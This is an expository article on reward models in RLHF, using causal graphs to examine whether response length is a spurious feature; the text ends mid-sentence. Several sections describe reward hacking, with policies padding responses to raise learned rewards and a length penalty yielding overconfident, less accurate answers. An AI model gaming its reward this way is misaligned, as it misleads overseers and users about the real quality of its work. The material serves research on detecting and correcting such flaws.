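# Using causal structure to remove spurious features such as response length from reward models

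## Reward models, preference pairs and causal graphs

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Chatbot developers train one on human judgments and then use its scores to tune the chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model learns to reward almost anything that separates good responses from bad ones in its training data. If the better responses happen to be longer, use more bold type or agree with the user more readily, the scores will tend to rise with length, bold type and agreement. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the human judgment in the data but should not itself change the reward.

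Response length is the best-studied spurious feature in reward models. One family of remedies starts from a causal diagram of how a person compares two responses. The diagram implies certain statistical relationships that a good reward should satisfy, and the remedies change the training so that the reward satisfies them.

### Learning from comparisons

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each of which has two responses to the same prompt and a label that marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The labeler may be a paid annotator, a crowd of website visitors voting on answers, or another language model.

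The usual recipe assumes that every response has a hidden score, and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published this model in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training looks for the $r$ that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the loss

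$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. A model that puts the chosen response 2 points ahead gives that choice a probability of 0.88 and incurs a loss of 0.13. Two points the wrong way round costs 2.13. Equal scores cost 0.69, the price of a coin flip. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe the common starting point for $r$: a language model that has already gone through fine-tuning on example responses, with its final layer swapped for one that outputs a single number.

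The loss depends only on differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 points to every response to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so comparisons determine the reward only up to a shift that depends on the prompt, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. A 7 on one prompt therefore can't be compared with a 3 on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes a more troublesome ambiguity, in which many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, and under some of them a spurious feature looks just like a relevant one.

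A pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses at once and outputs "A" or "B", rather than scoring each response separately. The probability it gives to "A" is the estimate of $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) chose this design in *RRM* for its flexibility, since it can represent everything a Bradley-Terry model can, as well as circular preferences that no single score could produce. They randomly swap the order of the two responses during training because the model could otherwise learn to favor a position.

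### What the reward is for

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training. The developer samples N responses from the language model and keeps the one with the highest reward.

The alternative is to change the language model (the "policy") so that it produces high-reward responses in the first place. The standard objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

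where the second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, so small errors in the reward can have large effects. For example, if fifty words of padding raise the reward by 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, training makes the padded version 2.7 times as likely, relative to the unpadded one, as it was before.

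Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly because there are far too many possible responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works toward it in steps. It samples responses from the current policy, scores them, makes the better-than-expected ones more probable, and clips each update to keep the step from going too far. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) uses the same clipping. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* that GRPO samples a group of responses to one prompt and measures each reward against the group's mean and standard deviation, so it doesn't need a second model to predict the expected reward.

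Direct preference optimization (DPO) turns the exact solution around. Solving it for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss in the policy's own probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

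DPO can train on preference pairs without a reward model, but a reward model may still supply the labels. Liu and colleagues generated five responses per prompt, used their reward model to compare them, and ran DPO on the best and the worst.

All of these methods push toward high scores, including scores that are high by mistake. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the reward to score higher without getting better at what the designers wanted. Discouraging one kind of reward hacking can lead to another. Lamparth and colleagues tuned a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for every token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, fell. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy had changed.

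### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Leaving an arrow out is the stronger assumption, because it rules out any direct influence.

Rain wets the pavement, and wet pavement makes people fall, which forms the chain rain → wet pavement → falls. Falls are more common on rainy days, but once we know the pavement is wet, the chance of a fall is the same whether rain or a street-cleaning truck wet it.

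In a fork, one cause has two effects. Cold snaps raise heating bills and burst pipes, so more pipes burst in weeks with high heating bills, even though the bills don't cause the bursts. The association disappears among weeks with the same temperature.

A collider differs from the other structures because conditioning on it can create an association between its causes. A restaurant may stay open because its food is good or because its location is good (food → survival ← location). Suppose food and location are unrelated among new restaurants. If we look only at restaurants still open after ten years, the two are related, because one that survived in a terrible location probably has excellent food.

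Two variables $A$ and $B$ are conditionally independent given $C$, written $A \perp B \mid C$, if knowing $B$ adds no information about $A$ once $C is known, so that $P(A \mid B, C) = P(A \mid C)$. Conditioning on the middle variable makes the outer two independent in the first two examples and dependent in the restaurant example.

The d-separation rule extends this to graphs of any size. It concerns the paths between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A set $S$ of known variables blocks a path if $S$ contains a variable that is not a collider on that path, or if the path has a collider such that neither it nor anything downstream of it is in $S$. If $S$ blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given $S$ in every probability distribution that fits the graph. The converse also requires faithfulness, the assumption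 that the data contain no independences beyond those that the graph implies. Two causal paths that exactly cancel each other would violate it. Liu and colleagues assume faithfulness outright.

Suppose careful writers tend to write responses that are longer and more often correct, and the labeler chooses the correct response. The causal graph is length ← care → correctness → label. Without conditioning on anything, the path between length and label is open, so length predicts the label. Conditioning on correctness blocks the path, and length then adds no information about the label. If the labeler also likes long responses, the graph has a direct arrow from length to label, which conditioning on other variables can't block. The label is then a collider between correctness and length, so studying only the chosen responses can distort the relationship between the two.

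### Seeing a long response and making one

An example with invented numbers illustrates that graph. Half of all responses come from careful writers, who write at length 80% of the time and are correct 90% of the time. The other half come from careless writers, for whom the figures are 20% and 50%. Within each group, length and correctness are independent. Yet overall, a long response is correct 82% of the time and a short one only 58%, because a long response probably came from a careful writer.

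Now pad every response until it is long. The share of correct responses is 70%, exactly what it was before.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation distinguishes the two quantities as $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{long}) = 0.82$ and $P(\text{correct} \mid do(\text{long})) = 0.70$. The *do* marks an intervention, which sets a variable from outside. In the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable and keeps all the others. Deleting the arrow from care to length leaves no path between length and correctness.

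From the responses labelers compared, a reward model can learn that longer responses tend to win. This is true in the preference data because longer responses there tend to be more careful. PPO then trains the policy to maximize the learned reward, which the policy can increase by padding its responses. Padding adds length without care, so length stops being a sign of a better response.

### How strong the shortcut is

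Liu and colleagues point out that if 80% of the chosen responses are longer than their rejected partners, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), without using the prompt. A pairwise model that looks only at length and gives the longer response an 80% chance of being chosen has a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.50, down from 0.69 for a model that gives both responses equal chances.

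Real data are less lopsided. Liu and colleagues trained on 700,000 pairs that the RLHFlow project curated from eight public datasets, and the chosen response was longer in about 60% of them. The token counter's loss on this mixture is 0.67, barely better than a coin flip's. Judged by that loss alone, length looks like a minor problem.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, had already found otherwise. They trained reward models and policies from the 7-billion-parameter Llama on three datasets: WebGPT (long answers to questions, with human labels), Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues, with machine-generated preferences).

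| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Mean tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate after PPO with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after PPO with a length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

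The fourth row comes from sorting responses into buckets 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each bucket. On WebGPT, nearly all of the gain came from moving into longer buckets, and only 2.0% occurred within buckets. That figure is not very reliable, because responses before and after PPO had few lengths in common. With a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the lengths closer together, the share was 15.1%. Stack's share is higher partly because its responses started near the length limit and had little room to grow.

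For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a reward for closeness to a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. The resulting policies beat the starting model about as often as ordinary PPO did. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may be biased toward longer responses, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave longer responses than length-only PPO (141 tokens against 118) and won only 48% of the time. So training for length changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suspect this is due to the KL term, which penalizes distance from the starting model, because empty repetition would move the policy far from that model and more descriptive writing would not. The experiment is strong evidence against the learned rewards,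 which did no better than a reward based only on length. It is weaker evidence that RLHF improves only length.

The reward had a correlation of 0.72 with length, although the longer response won in only 56% of the training pairs. Singhal and colleagues tracked each pair over several rounds of training and found that the reward models stayed close to undecided on most of them. The pairs with confident predictions were largely those where the longer response won, and the confident mistakes were largely on pairs where it lost. Length was easy to learn, and balancing the pairs by length did not always remove the bias towards it.

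### Whether current reward models still favor length

Those reward models date from 2023. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested one model of that generation, OpenAssistant's DeBERTa-based model, and four newer ones. For grade-school math problems, they collected an incorrect solution and a correct one of similar length (184 and 171 words on average), then had a language model rewrite the correct one to be much longer (477 words). They counted how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The last column gives the correlation between reward and length across RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models.

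| Reward model | Correct and concise | Correct and verbose | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |

The old model distinguished right answers from wrong ones only when the right answer was longer. The newer models have the opposite bias and more often rank a wrong answer above a right one when the right one is wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting for verbosity when they curated the training data. The test covers only math, and the rewriting may have introduced errors, but the AllenAI model's 25-point drop seems too large to attribute to clumsy rewriting.

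Yet the last column is positive for every model. The two measurements differ because rewriting an answer comes close to intervening on its length, whereas the correlation is computed on unaltered responses, and the longer ones may well be better. The correlation also pools responses to different prompts, and the level of the reward is partly arbitrary across prompts. The correlation within a single prompt is what matters for best-of-N, and Fein and colleagues found that its mean absolute value was only 0.10 across 64 candidate responses to general instructions. Singhal and colleagues found 0.55 to 0.72 on the comparable measure, though with different prompts and policies.

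Policies trained against newer reward models still produce longer outputs over time, though the increase is much smaller than it was in 2023. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tuned two models against Skywork-Llama-8B with no length control. Average output, including the reasoning before the answer, grew by about 10% for each model, from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens for Qwen3-4B and from 6,571 to 7,199 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Both models scored higher on dialogue and creative writing but lower on IFBench, a test of instruction following.

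The kind of prompt used in training also affects response length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a base model averaged 668 tokens on the general instructions of the AlpacaEval benchmark. Reinforcement learning with a reward model raised that average to 729 when the training prompts were chat and cut it to 400 when they were math. Some of the 61 extra tokens may be useful in answering an open-ended question.

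## When response length is a spurious feature

A longer proof may be better because it supplies a missing step, or it may just have a wordier introduction. Preference data contain both kinds of difference, and raters may prefer the longer response in either case. Calling length a spurious feature is a claim about which of these differences the reward should respond to, so "spurious" needs an exact definition.

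### What makes a feature spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Holding back the tide would not change how bright the night is, but the correlation is stable and could still be useful.

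This meaning doesn't fit reward models very well. If labelers enjoy long responses for their own sake, length causes the label, so a statistician would not call the correlation spurious. Yet many people call this length bias, and Wang and colleagues draw it as an arrow from length to the label. A looser meaning, which *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) describes as common but rarely formalized, covers features that are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. That doesn't fit either, because a taste for length could be consistent across groups of labelers. We need to know whether length should change the reward we want, and we may not be able to determine that from the labels we have.

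Lamparth and colleagues give a definition in terms of the true reward $R$. Take a list of measurable features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, such as length, confidence and flattery. Feature $i$ is spurious if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

Feature $i$ is spurious if it adds nothing to our estimate of the true reward once we know the prompt and all the other features. In the causal version of this definition, the causal graph has no arrow directly from the feature to the true reward, although the feature may still affect the reward through other features. The two versions agree only under further assumptions, including that no hidden cause influences both the features and the reward.

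The answer therefore depends on the list. If the list contains only length, confidence and flattery, length is not spurious, because longer responses tend to be more comprehensive and neither of the other two features captures that. Lamparth and colleagues count comprehensiveness as a direct contribution of length. If we add comprehensiveness to the list, length may become spurious. A list can also be too detailed. If the other features determine the exact wording of a response, they also determine its length, and length trivially meets the definition of a spurious feature. To rule this out, Lamparth and colleagues require that for every response there be another that differs in the feature in question and matches it in all the others on the list.

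Whether length is spurious depends on what counts as content. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) defines content at a workable middle level of detail. Two responses have the same content if they convey the same meaning, whatever their tone, redundancy or structure, and the same length if they fall into the same one of five length bins.

### Three reasons why longer responses win

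The most benign reason for preferring longer responses is that good content takes space. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 answer questions under various instructions, then judge the results against its ordinary answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But answers pasted three times lost to the single copy more often than they won, and so did answers padded with broad, unrelated details. Hu and colleagues conclude that length helps mainly by adding information. However, GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, and people may judge differently. In one example from the paper, people preferred a concise answer to the wordy one GPT-4 chose.

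If longer responses were better only because they contain more content, the reward should depend on content, and it would still correlate with length. Forcing that correlation to zero would mean rewarding content less. But a reward model can't verify everything, so length is some evidence of care until the policy learns to pad its responses.

Labelers may also like length itself or take it as a sign of effort. It is disputed whether the reward should reflect this preference, and the answer depends partly on why labelers have it.

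Finally, length may correlate with quality because of how someone assembled the dataset. Suppose every pair compares a large model's response with a small model's, and the large model's responses are both better and longer. Length then indicates which model wrote the response. If the developers switch to a large model that writes less than the small one, the correlation reverses. A reward model should ignore this kind of correlation entirely. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) base their method on the assumption that the relationship between content and reward would stay the same if someone collected the data again with another labeler or another source of responses, while correlations with length or formatting might not.

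A preference dataset doesn't show how much each of these reasons contributes. In the datasets that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer response was preferred in a modest majority of comparisons, and any mixture of the three reasons could have produced that result.

### Total effect and controlled direct effect

Write $W$ for the length of a response and $C$ for its content. The total effect of moving from length $w$ to length $w'$ lets the content change along with the length:

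$$\mathrm{TE} = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, do(W = w')] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, do(W = w)]$$

The controlled direct effect keeps the content at some fixed $c$:

$$\mathrm{CDE}(c) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, do(W = w', C = c)] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, do(W = w, C = c)]$$

For example, suppose a complete answer covers five points. A 100-word answer covers two of them, and a 300-word answer covers all five. Each point adds 2 to the answer's value, and every 100 words subtracts 0.5 for the reader's time. The short answer is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 and the long one 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, so the total effect of the extra length is +5. If the writer pads the two-point answer to 300 words without adding a point, it is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, so the controlled direct effect is −1.

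The total effect of length should not be zero here, because that would make a two-point answer as good as a five-point one. The controlled direct effect is a better candidate for zero, but even that is slightly negative in this example because padding wastes the reader's time. Setting it to exactly zero means either leaving reading time out of the reward or counting concision as part of the content. Kim and colleagues come close to requiring exactly zero. When two responses are equal in content, they label a preference for the longer one as length bias and a preference for the shorter one as implausible. Fein and colleagues reject "global length neutrality" as a goal. They want length to make no difference once correctness is fixed, so that wordiness alone never puts a wrong answer ahead of a right one.

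The total effect also depends on how we set the length. Padding a finished response doesn't change its content, so the total effect equals the direct effect. Asking the writer for 300 words instead of 100 lets the writer say more. These two interventions on length can have opposite effects on quality.

Most published corrections estimate neither quantity. Lamparth and colleagues note that these corrections typically measure how strongly reward correlates with length across a set of responses and then subtract that association. Estimating the controlled direct effect requires intervening on the responses or making strong independence assumptions, which preference data alone don't justify.

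### Five hard cases

A padded answer is the easiest of the five cases. Its content hasn't changed, so length can affect the reward only directly, and the reward should stay the same or fall slightly.

A full proof and a sketch can reach the same correct result. If "content" means only the correctness of the result, any preference for the full proof looks like a bonus for length, and a reward model trained to ignore length at a given level of correctness would learn to give them equal scores. But the full proof has more content if content includes the steps that the proof justifies. The equal scores would then be a mistake caused by too crude a description of content, which a better training method wouldn't fix.

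When a prompt asks for one sentence, length is part of the task. A response that adds two more sentences disobeys the instruction even if both are accurate and only restate the first, so the controlled direct effect of length should be negative. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes features that are irrelevant to the label, like the punctuation in a film review, from features whose effect depends on context, like the word "not", which even an ideal reader must use. Length is like punctuation for some prompts and like "not" for others. The annotation guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) have people rate verbosity relative to what the prompt asked for, so two responses with the same number of words can get opposite ratings.

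When a request is harmful, the alternative to a short refusal may be 500 words of working instructions, which is worse because of what it contains. Adding a reason or a safer suggestion to the refusal might improve it, while adding the instructions would ruin it, so the total effect of length on quality can be positive or negative. If a reward model has to give short and long responses the same average score on such prompts, it must score refusals lower or harmful answers higher.

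The last case is a reader who prefers detail. *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) includes a dataset of preferences for invented types of people. Chosen and rejected responses had about the same length overall, but for AI professors the chosen ones were clearly longer. A language model generated these preferences, so they show what such a reader might want, not what real professors want. If the reward model's input identifies the reader, the reader's taste works like an instruction in the prompt. Otherwise, the model will learn some average over readers and apply it to everyone.

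Even knowing that a user prefers short answers doesn't settle how long a response should be, because the user probably still wants the warnings. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), some prompts told models about this preference. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of decision-critical items it kept fell from 88% to 70%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, that share fell from 96% to 89%. The models cut optional items more heavily than critical ones. Most of the loss of critical items came from the answers being shorter, but the stated preference also had a small effect among answers of equal length.

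### Bullet points and agreement with the user

Like length, bullet points are valuable on some prompts and not others. They suit a list of installation steps but not a letter of condolence. They are harder to isolate than length because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, the length of a response limits how many countable items it can contain. A very short response, for example, has no counterpart of the same length with twenty bullets. We can still compare the same sentences with and without bullet marks. If the list format makes the installation steps easier to follow, it improves the response, so it isn't a spurious feature on that prompt.

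Agreement with the user is even harder to treat as a spurious feature. Suppose the user claims that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A correct response must disagree, so agreement can't vary while correctness stays the same unless we change the user's claim. If the reward didn't depend on agreement at all, it couldn't depend on whether the response was true. The phrasing can still vary, however. Wang and colleagues built a test in which the user tentatively suggests the correct answer, and "Yes, you are right." opens the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected one in the other 20%. The phrase can be a spurious feature even though agreeing with a correct user is part of a correct answer.

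### What people do when only the length changes

The cleanest evidence on human raters comes from peer review. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) took ten reviews of papers submitted to the machine learning conference NeurIPS and made a longer version of each by hand. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding new information. They then randomly assigned 458 experienced reviewers to rate either the original or the padded version of one review.

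| Criterion | Scale | Rise in mean rating | Chance that the padded version rates higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 7 points | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Coverage | 5 points | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Constructiveness | 5 points | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Substantiation | 5 points | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Understanding | 5 points | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The last column compares a random rating of the padded version with a random rating of the original, so 0.50 would mean no effect. Padding raised ratings on every criterion. The effect was largest on coverage, which measures whether the review deals with everything it should, even though the padded reviews covered nothing more than the originals.

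This comes close to directly measuring the controlled direct effect on human ratings, but each evaluator saw only one version. A preference labeler who sees both responses side by side might notice that one repeats itself, so the effect on preference pairs could be smaller. Chatbot responses also differ from peer reviews, and a busy reviewer may skim more or less than a paid annotator.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) tested the effect of length in a setting closer to chatbot use. Participants read a language model's answer to a question, with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. One experiment, with 179 participants, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. A language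 model wrote the explanations at each length, so the content was not strictly constant, and the longer ones may have included additional reasons. The study's strength is that the questions have right answers, so becoming more confident without better grounds is a mistake rather than a matter of taste.

Observational comparisons are consistent with this but can't separate the effect of length from that of content. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), which compares human and machine judgments of multilingual responses, people chose the longer response slightly more often than the shorter one. This tendency grew with the difference in length, then weakened once the difference passed 100 words. *PARIKSHA* suggests that the longest responses may have contained gibberish, in which case people were responding to content.

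### Which preferences the reward should match

If a reward model is meant to predict what labelers choose, their real preference for length is useful information, and removing it makes the model worse. If the model is meant to score quality as labelers would judge it on reflection, with time to notice the padding, the same preference may be bias. Wang and colleagues describe their method as separating true causes from spurious ones, but concede in a footnote that "true" means what the user, presumably the person applying the method, believes to be true. The method can enforce a decision that length shouldn't matter, but someone has to make that decision first.

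Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, defend what they call the legitimate influence of length. They argue that people who ask for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old tend to want a longer answer than people who ask what makes garlic spicy. On the WebGPT data, their ordinary reward model agreed with the labels 62.2% of the time. Two standard corrections for length lowered that to 59.1% and 57.9%. The corrections raised the failure rate from 19% to 44% and 45% on pairs the paper classed as length-sensitive, but cut it from 64% to 37% and 39% on length-neutral pairs.

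These numbers are weaker evidence than they appear. Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by how the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses compared, and the ordinary model's failure rates suggest that the longer response won in most of the length-sensitive pairs. Any model that relies less on length will tend to do worse on those pairs and better on the rest. The overall drop in accuracy doesn't settle the matter either, since it measures agreement with labels whose reliability is in question. Bu and colleagues' own model, which adjusts the weight of length based on the prompt, provides stronger evidence. It reached 63.2% accuracy with almost no overall correlation between reward and length. Some of the labelers' preference for length apparently depends on the question, as it should if length is sometimes part of what the person wants. However, the gain over the ordinary model is only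 one percentage point.

The choice of baseline can hide the same dispute. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) finds that GPT-4 generally prefers longer answers, but reasonably does not call this a bias on that evidence alone, since the longer answers may be better. It then uses human judgments as the standard. This comparison can show whether GPT-4 likes length more than people do, but it cannot detect a preference for padding that GPT-4 and people share.

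Checking for stability across labelers, the property that Srivastava and colleagues assume for content, also doesn't identify the preference for length as spurious, because a bias that most people share will persist when the labelers change. In the peer-review experiment, padding raised the overall rating by 0.58 among ordinary reviewers and by 0.39 among the meta-reviewers who oversee them.

The best argument for matching the labelers is that nobody can observe reflective quality, so developers who correct for length may just be substituting their own taste. This argument has some force when readers knowingly prefer detail, but much less when responses are padded. The evaluators who rated the padded reviews higher on coverage were mistaken about what the reviews covered, rather than expressing a preference for length, so there is no reason to build their error into a reward meant to serve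 them.

People may also choose responses that are not the most helpful to them. In a study of students using an AI tutor, *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), each additional 100 words in the tutor's answer was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after accounting for length. A reward based on learning might therefore favor examples and penalize other added words. However, the study did not vary length experimentally, and the tutor may have written more for students who were already struggling.

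## Causal graphs proposed for human preference data

Each explanation for why labelers prefer longer responses corresponds to different arrows in a causal graph. If good content takes more words, an arrow runs from content to length. If labelers like length for its own sake, an arrow runs from length to the label. If every pair compares a response from a large model with one from a small model, arrows run from the choice of model to both length and content. Five papers from 2024 to 2026 use a causal graph to motivate a training method, and their graphs differ in which of these arrows they include.

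### The five graphs

In the graph by Liu and colleagues, the prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, a single number for how much better one response serves the prompt than the other. The responses alone determine an artifact, also a single number, which stands for length, formatting and stock opening phrases. The contextual signal has an arrow to the label. The paper considers the graph both with and without an arrow from the artifact to the label. Without that arrow, length adds no information about the label once we know the contextual signal. The graph has no arrow from the prompt to the artifact, since we can count the words in a response without reading the prompt.

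Wang and colleagues' causal graph has four variables: a spurious factor such as length, the text of the prompt and response, the true reward, and the label. The true reward influences the label, and a separate arrow from length to the label represents labelers' bias. Length also influences the text, except for one component that would be the same at any length. The ideal reward depends only on that component.

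The caption of their diagram describes this component as independent of length, but the main text says the independent component is a different one, the one with no direct influence on the label. Their argument for penalizing length depends on the caption's version. That version is a strong assumption because independence also rules out common causes, such as a writer's care, which linked length to correctness in the earlier example.

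Srivastava and colleagues divide the attributes of a response into causal ones, such as factuality and relevance, and spurious ones, such as length and formatting. The prompt and the causal attributes determine the true reward. Spurious attributes have no arrow to the true reward, so they don't help predict it once we know the prompt and the causal attributes. They may still correlate with either for reasons outside the graph. Srivastava and colleagues assume that spurious attributes far outnumber causal ones and are mostly unknown.

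*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a causal graph of a reward model rather than of a labeler. The graph has arrows from the prompt and response to causal and non-causal factors, and in an ordinary reward model both kinds of factors have arrows to the predicted reward. The paper's method, CausalRM, tries to remove the arrow from the non-causal factors to the reward. The paper states the goal as independence between the reward and the non-causal factors, but removing the arrow doesn't guarantee this, because the path non-causal factors ← prompt and response → causal factors → reward stays open. For example, if longer solutions are more often correct, a reward that depends only on correctness will still correlate with length.

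Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the writing of the response. The prompt contains an intention, and the response combines this intention with everything else that goes into writing it, which they call the artifact. They assume that the artifact is independent of both the prompt and the intention. They also assume that the two parts simply add up in the response's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside a language model:

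$$y = f(w) + g(z)$$

Here $w$ is the intention, $z$ is the artifact, and the last variable is again the reward model's output. The paper's method, CARP, strengthens the effect of the intention on that output.

### Where the graphs disagree

| Graph | Last variable | Arrow from length to it | Content and length | Length and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Label | Open question | No arrow between them | No direct arrow |
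| Wang and colleagues | Label | Yes | Length shapes part of the text | Prompt is part of the text |
| Srivastava and colleagues | True reward | No | Arrows possible both ways | May be correlated |
| Yang and colleagues | Model's reward | Yes, until training removes it | No arrow between them | No separate variable for the prompt |
| Lu and colleagues | Model's reward | Through the response | Independent | Independent |

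The graphs disagree about length partly because they end in different variables. A labeler may be biased toward length even though length doesn't affect the true reward, so Wang and colleagues' graph can include an arrow from length without contradicting Srivastava and colleagues' graph, which omits it. The two graphs that end in a model's reward have no variable for the human label, so they are compatible with any amount of labeler bias.

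Liu and colleagues' graph is harder to classify. Its last variable is the preference label, and they describe their training data as eliminating the arrow from the artifact to that label. But adding training data can only change what the reward model learns, not how labelers made their recorded choices, so the eliminated arrow must be inside the model.

The disagreement over content and length is more substantial. When discussing their experiments, Srivastava and colleagues allow influence in both directions, warning that paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content and mentioning that length may change when clarity does. Yet their theoretical analysis assumes that spurious attributes are never effects of causal ones. Length violates that assumption, since adding a missing step to a proof makes the proof longer. The theorem that bounds the error in recovering the true reward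 relies on the assumption, so it doesn't cover length, one of the paper's main examples of a spurious attribute.

Part of the difficulty is that "length" can mean either the length a writer aims for or the word count of the finished response. A writer told to use 300 words chooses what to say with that target in mind, so the target influences the content. The word count is a consequence of the text. Wang and colleagues' arrow from length to text fits the writer's target, while Liu and colleagues' arrow from responses to artifact fits the word count.

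"Independent of the prompt" is also ambiguous. Liu and colleagues use it to mean that the artifact can be computed without the prompt, while Lu and colleagues use it to mean that knowing the prompt doesn't help predict the artifact. Word count meets only the first condition, since a request for a proof gets a longer response than a request for a synonym. Lu and colleagues' assumption is plausible only for the variation in length among responses to the same prompt. Even then, the additive formula requires that extra wordiness change the embedding in the same way for every prompt.

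Safety causes problems for both graphs. A safe response is often preferable to a dangerous one whatever the prompt, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that such prompt-independent signals can legitimately affect the label, but their graph doesn't allow for this. Lu and colleagues' graph has an arrow from intention to reward, which is a problem for harmful prompts because a refusal goes against the intention behind the prompt. They disable their method's extra training signal on the most extreme examples, which make up about 7% of the training pairs for their larger model.

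### When quality and length move together

Liu and colleagues give a short proof that ordinary reward-model training can't always tell whether the arrow from artifact to label exists. Let $S$ be the contextual signal and $A$ the artifact. Leaving out a noise term, suppose the first response wins with probability

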